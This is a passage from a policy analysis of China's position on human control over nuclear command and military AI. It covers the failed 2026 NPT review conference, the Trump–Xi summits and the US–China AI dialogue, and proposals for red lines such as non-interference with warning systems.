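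China replied that its policy had not changed. Sun promised that China would keep its self-defensive strategy, no-first-use pledge and minimum level of forces, and accused the United States of exaggerating foreign threats to justify spending trillions of dollars on its own weapons. China said in its national report that it has conducted the fewest nuclear tests of the five nuclear-weapon states and closed some of its weapons facilities. Jiang attributes the modernisation to other states' efforts to weaken China's ability to retaliate.

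This reply addresses China's intentions more than its secrecy. In September 2025 China paraded land-, sea- and air-based nuclear missiles together for the first time, which showed foreign observers something about the types of weapons it has, but not how many it has or plans to build. Adding 100 warheads a year could be consistent with a purely retaliatory strategy, but outsiders cannot judge whether it is as long as China declines to say what its minimum level would be.

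### Why human control is easier to accept

Most of China's objections to common obligations do not apply to the Lima affirmation. China can repeat it without publishing data, admitting inspectors or limiting its forces. A promise that a human will make the decision to use nuclear weapons requires the same of a state with 600 warheads as of one with 4,000, and China can make it without waiting for the United States and Russia to disarm.

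The General Assembly resolution called for more, but it made any reporting to other forums voluntary and subject to national security, which are the conditions China usually sets. China still abstained, even on keeping the subject on the agenda. This suggests it is reluctant to discuss nuclear command in a large multilateral forum on any terms, though its complaint about the resolution's balance may also have been enough to decide the vote.

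### How the AI language left the final document

The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated five drafts of the final document, which shrank from 13 pages to eight. Human control over nuclear command initially had unusually broad support. Sethi and Samudra name the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, as well as Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of the language. Cambodia stressed that no state could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

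The third draft called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control" over nuclear weapon systems and for steps to reduce the risks of AI. The fourth, which Viet circulated on 21 May, omitted both. *One Day To Go*, Hassan Elbahtimy's (2026) comparison of the two drafts, reports that the fourth draft had only a general reference to discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies. The mention of benefits addressed a complaint that several nuclear-armed states had made about the General Assembly resolution.

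Russia had objected to the language on human control as unnecessary, and InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone had opposed it in earlier drafts. None of these accounts shows China objecting to the language or defending it. Because Viet held the plenary sessions on the drafts in private, public evidence cannot establish what Chinese delegates said about it.

Sethi and Samudra nonetheless blame the nuclear-armed states as a group, and suspect that these states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. Their main evidence is that the deletion came so soon after the General Assembly vote. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon States working together to remove specific commitments from the drafts, but these concern the number and role of nuclear weapons, and Flatoff and Kimball do not mention AI. Russia's objection is therefore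 the best-supported explanation, and China's part in the deletion remains unknown.

The fourth draft's wording on risk reduction was close to what China wanted. The third draft had urged nuclear-weapon States to keep their forces at the "lowest feasible levels of alert" and to agree on notifications and data exchanges. In the fourth, they were only to "explore voluntary measures", and the text added that "there are no one-size-fits-all measures". Chinese diplomats had used almost the same phrase about transparency in Main Committee I. The similarity does not prove that China obtained the change, and other deletions went against its wishes. China had wanted the conference to express concern about the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, but Viet removed every reference to the treaty.

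Another proposal, which survived into the last draft, would have required each nuclear-weapon State to discuss its national report in a session of the next review conference, in 2031. According to Elbahtimy, the UN disarmament office would have collected other parties' questions in advance. A government could then have asked China what it means by human control in its pledge and whether the term covers warning systems.

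### Why the conference failed

Viet announced on 22 May that there was no consensus and did not put the document forward for a decision. He said governments disagreed on more than one section, but a very important reason was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping this sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. China had sided with Iran on the attacks, and its working paper asked the conference to express concern about the American strikes.

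Sethi and Samudra see the Iran dispute as part of a longer decline in cooperation, in which the nuclear-weapon States no longer bring their allies and partners to a common position. This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. There is no evidence that AI caused the failure. The specific language on human control was gone from the draft by the day before the conference failed, and it does not appear in any of these accounts as a reason for the failure.

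### The UN exchanges of June 2026

Three weeks later, on 15 June, China raised human control again at informal exchanges in Geneva, which the broader General Assembly resolution on military AI had set up. Ambassador Shen Jian said that "all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times" and called for a consensus-based framework open to every country, as summarised in Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

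The summary does not mention nuclear weapons or specify the relevant systems. If Shen meant to include nuclear weapons, his statement went further than the Lima affirmation, because it would apply to the systems themselves and at all times, including before any decision to use them.

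## The summits of 2026 and the return to bilateral talks

Xi met Donald Trump in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. China's accounts of the last two meetings do not repeat the Lima affirmation. After the Shenzhen meeting, a senior US official described a wider agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but China's account does not confirm it.

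### Beijing and the revival of talks on AI

At first neither government publicised what the leaders had said about AI in Beijing. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither government's official summary of the talks explicitly mentioned technology. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that Xi and Trump had agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website.

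The leaders also agreed in Beijing to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", a phrase used in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). In arms control, strategic stability means that no nuclear power has reason to strike first or to engage in an arms race. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained the phrase much more broadly, as respect for each country's territory, political system and core interests, fairness in handling differences, and equality between the two states. His remark closest to nuclear policy was that neither side should seek "unilateral absolute advantage", which resembles the complaint China's ambassador made about the United States in 2022. China adopted the phrase without agreeing to the strategic stability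 talks it had refused in April.

### The Washington texts

Jake Sullivan had expected military channels to develop the Lima agreement, but under Trump the Treasury took charge of the talks on AI. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return to office. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Bessent focused on a channel for AI incidents when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit.

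Xi's state visit followed on 23–25 September, and both governments published lists of results. The seventh of eight points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets up an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House described both arrangements in almost the same words, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and Berkowitz.

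The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout, and the Chinese readout of Xi's remarks in Shenzhen also used that term. The difference in terms is not substantive, but it is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

China's list ends with a separate sentence on the two militaries, which agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the memorandum to the Chinese statement, which it describes as light on details.

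The Chinese list does not mention nuclear command, and it mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran's promise not to develop them. The passages on AI that Stan and Berkowitz quote from the White House fact sheet do not mention nuclear command either.

Nuclear command could still come up in either channel. For example, software in a Chinese early-warning centre could wrongly report an American launch, and officers might find the error only after their forces had gone on higher alert. If American satellites detected the change, Beijing would want to explain quickly that it was responding to a software fault, but it is unclear whether it should use the AI channel or the military one. As Stan points out, the White House did not define an AI incident. At the talks before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, which would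 presumably include a false warning. China has not publicly accepted the proposal. Beijing might also hesitate to tell Washington about a fault in a system meant to detect American launches.

Washington also limited the dialogue's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance". China had called in June for a framework on military AI open to every country, but the United States would discuss AI with it only on a narrower basis.

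Neither the Chinese readout from Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's later remarks mentions the exchange planned for November, so it is unclear whether officials held it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Reports of an agreement on military AI come from an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November, the day after the two leaders met. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters account, quotes him as saying the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that the technology should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He did not mention nuclear weapons, and there appears to be no written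 American version.

The Chinese readout is much less specific. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout attributes this to Xi alone and does not mention military or nuclear use. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so it could also have recorded one on military AI. Xi had already used the phrase at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

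| Statement | What it covers | Role of humans | Nuclear use named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima readouts, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Control" | Yes |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, 2026 | "Any military decisions"; "major" actions and operations | "Involved" | No |
| Xi in the Chinese readout of Shenzhen, 2026 | AI in general | "Control" | No |

If Bessent's account is accurate, the Shenzhen agreement is wider than the Lima affirmation. A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so the agreement would cover it without naming it, along with large conventional attacks. "Any military decisions" might also include a judgement that an attack is under way, which the Lima affirmation does not cover. But Bessent alternated between "any" decisions and "major" ones, and a spoken remark cannot support such a precise reading.

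The agreement would also require less of humans. An officer who forwards an order drafted by software is involved in the operation but may not control it. Replacing the Lima sentence with Bessent's wording would weaken the promise on nuclear use, although there is no sign that either government intends this.

Some evidence suggests that China accepted the general idea. Its national report in April endorsed prudence in developing military AI, and its ambassador told the United Nations in June that relevant weapon systems should stay under human control. But Bessent had a motive to overstate the agreement, which he presented as one of the main achievements of a trip that, in Reuters' judgement, produced few tangible victories. Trump was vaguer, saying that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented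 summit* (2026). Most likely, the leaders discussed the subject and broadly agreed, but did not settle on wording that either government could hold the other to.

### The three-power declaration

On the same day, Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin held the first meeting between the leaders of all three countries. They issued a short declaration, which does not mention AI. Its four points cover reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear weapons. The White House published it as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and Xinhua published it as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

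The nuclear point is two sentences long. The leaders first reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which the leaders of all five nuclear-weapon States had already said in January 2022. They then promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons", but set no date and do not say who will take part or at what level.

Xi's promise to discuss nuclear risks with both Washington and Moscow may look like a reversal. In April, China had turned down a United States proposal for multilateral talks on strategic stability and arms control.

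However, the American proposal covered arms control, which could lead to limits on China's forces, while the Shenzhen declaration does not mention limits, reductions or exchanges of data. China had already proposed talks on nuclear risk in its 2023 working paper, but it has consistently rejected three-way negotiations on reducing arsenals, and Reuters notes that the leaders announced no plans for them. Part of the new dialogue may not concern the three countries' own weapons, since preventing proliferation usually means stopping other states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

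Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but wanted disarmament diplomacy to follow.

China did agree to discuss nuclear risks with the United States and Russia before they make deep cuts in their arsenals, although it had earlier argued that the cuts should come first. It is also more willing to discuss crisis management. In 2024 its ambassador had played down guardrails and insisted that preventing crises should come first. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" among the three countries, according to *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026). The Chinese and American militaries were already preparing their memorandum by then.

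These changes affect whom China will talk to and on what terms, but they do not require it to disclose or limit anything. The declaration is therefore better described as a loose commitment than as a new nuclear policy. It would mean more if the three governments set a date and put their own forces on the agenda.

AI could enter the dialogue as a nuclear risk. Putin told the summit that Russia was ready to cooperate on AI governance, but Russia had opposed the language on human control at the NPT conference in May. A three-way text on human control might therefore be harder to agree on than a bilateral one.

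### Proposals for building on the Lima affirmation

Some American and Chinese experts want the two governments to go beyond the 2024 principle. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from September 2026, gives an American and a Chinese perspective on how the two countries could move towards agreeing on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic. It wants both countries to also weigh the possible benefits of such uses and to identify "mutually acceptable red lines". It proposes starting with unofficial talks among scholars, think tanks and retired officers, who could discuss risk assessment and decision-making in a crisis and help prepare for official talks.

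Another proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommends a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some practical or strategic value in them. The dialogue announced in Washington has a next meeting planned, but its subject, "risks and benefits", is very broad, so it fits their condition on scope poorly.

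One possible red line would be a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems, for example by having an AI agent break into an early-warning network or using software to feed false signals to a warning model. While the Lima affirmation commits each government to control its own decision, this promise would protect the other side's warning and communications, so that the human who decides has accurate information and can pass on an order.

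### Whether China would accept them

China has good reason to want a promise of non-interference, because its smaller force could suffer badly if an attacker cut the links between the Central Military Commission and the launch units. A general promise would also meet most of the conditions that made the Lima sentence acceptable to Beijing.

A pledge not to target nuclear command systems would be hard for the two governments to make precise. To protect particular satellites, headquarters or networks, China would have to identify them, and it tries to conceal that kind of information. If both sides left the systems undefined, each could later claim that its target had not been part of nuclear command. This would be a serious problem wherever a satellite or network also serves conventional forces.

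China may also want to keep its own option of interference. The 2018 Tsinghua University report suggested deceiving or attacking enemy sensors. Some of these could also warn the United States of a nuclear attack, so a ban on interfering with them would rule out a countermeasure that Chinese experts have recommended. The United States would face a similar choice about its own cyber operations. Bessent said after Shenzhen that an American lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

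Verification would be weak. A government that finds an intruder in its command network cannot easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage, and the same access may serve both purposes. The government may not even know which country is responsible or whether AI took part.

A red line on interference would not address Perry World House's doubt about the Lima affirmation either. If the main effects of military AI come from training, doctrine and routine use, two governments could respect the red line and still let their officers rely too much on AI advice. Limits on that reliance would have to cover warning and advice inside China's command system. China has said least about these functions, and its delegate called them sensitive when the General Assembly took them up in 2025.

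Political disputes could stop the talks before they reach any of these issues. China suspended nuclear consultations in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, and in Shenzhen Xi again told Trump to "do the right thing" on the island. Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, which Chinese officials had already complained about at the Geneva talks in 2024. The meeting went ahead, which suggests that for now Beijing does not want these disputes to end the dialogue.

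A short political statement therefore seems more likely than a detailed rule. China's easiest option would be to put what Bessent described in writing and keep the Lima sentence on nuclear use beside it. Xi and Trump could do this as soon as mid-December, when they are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.
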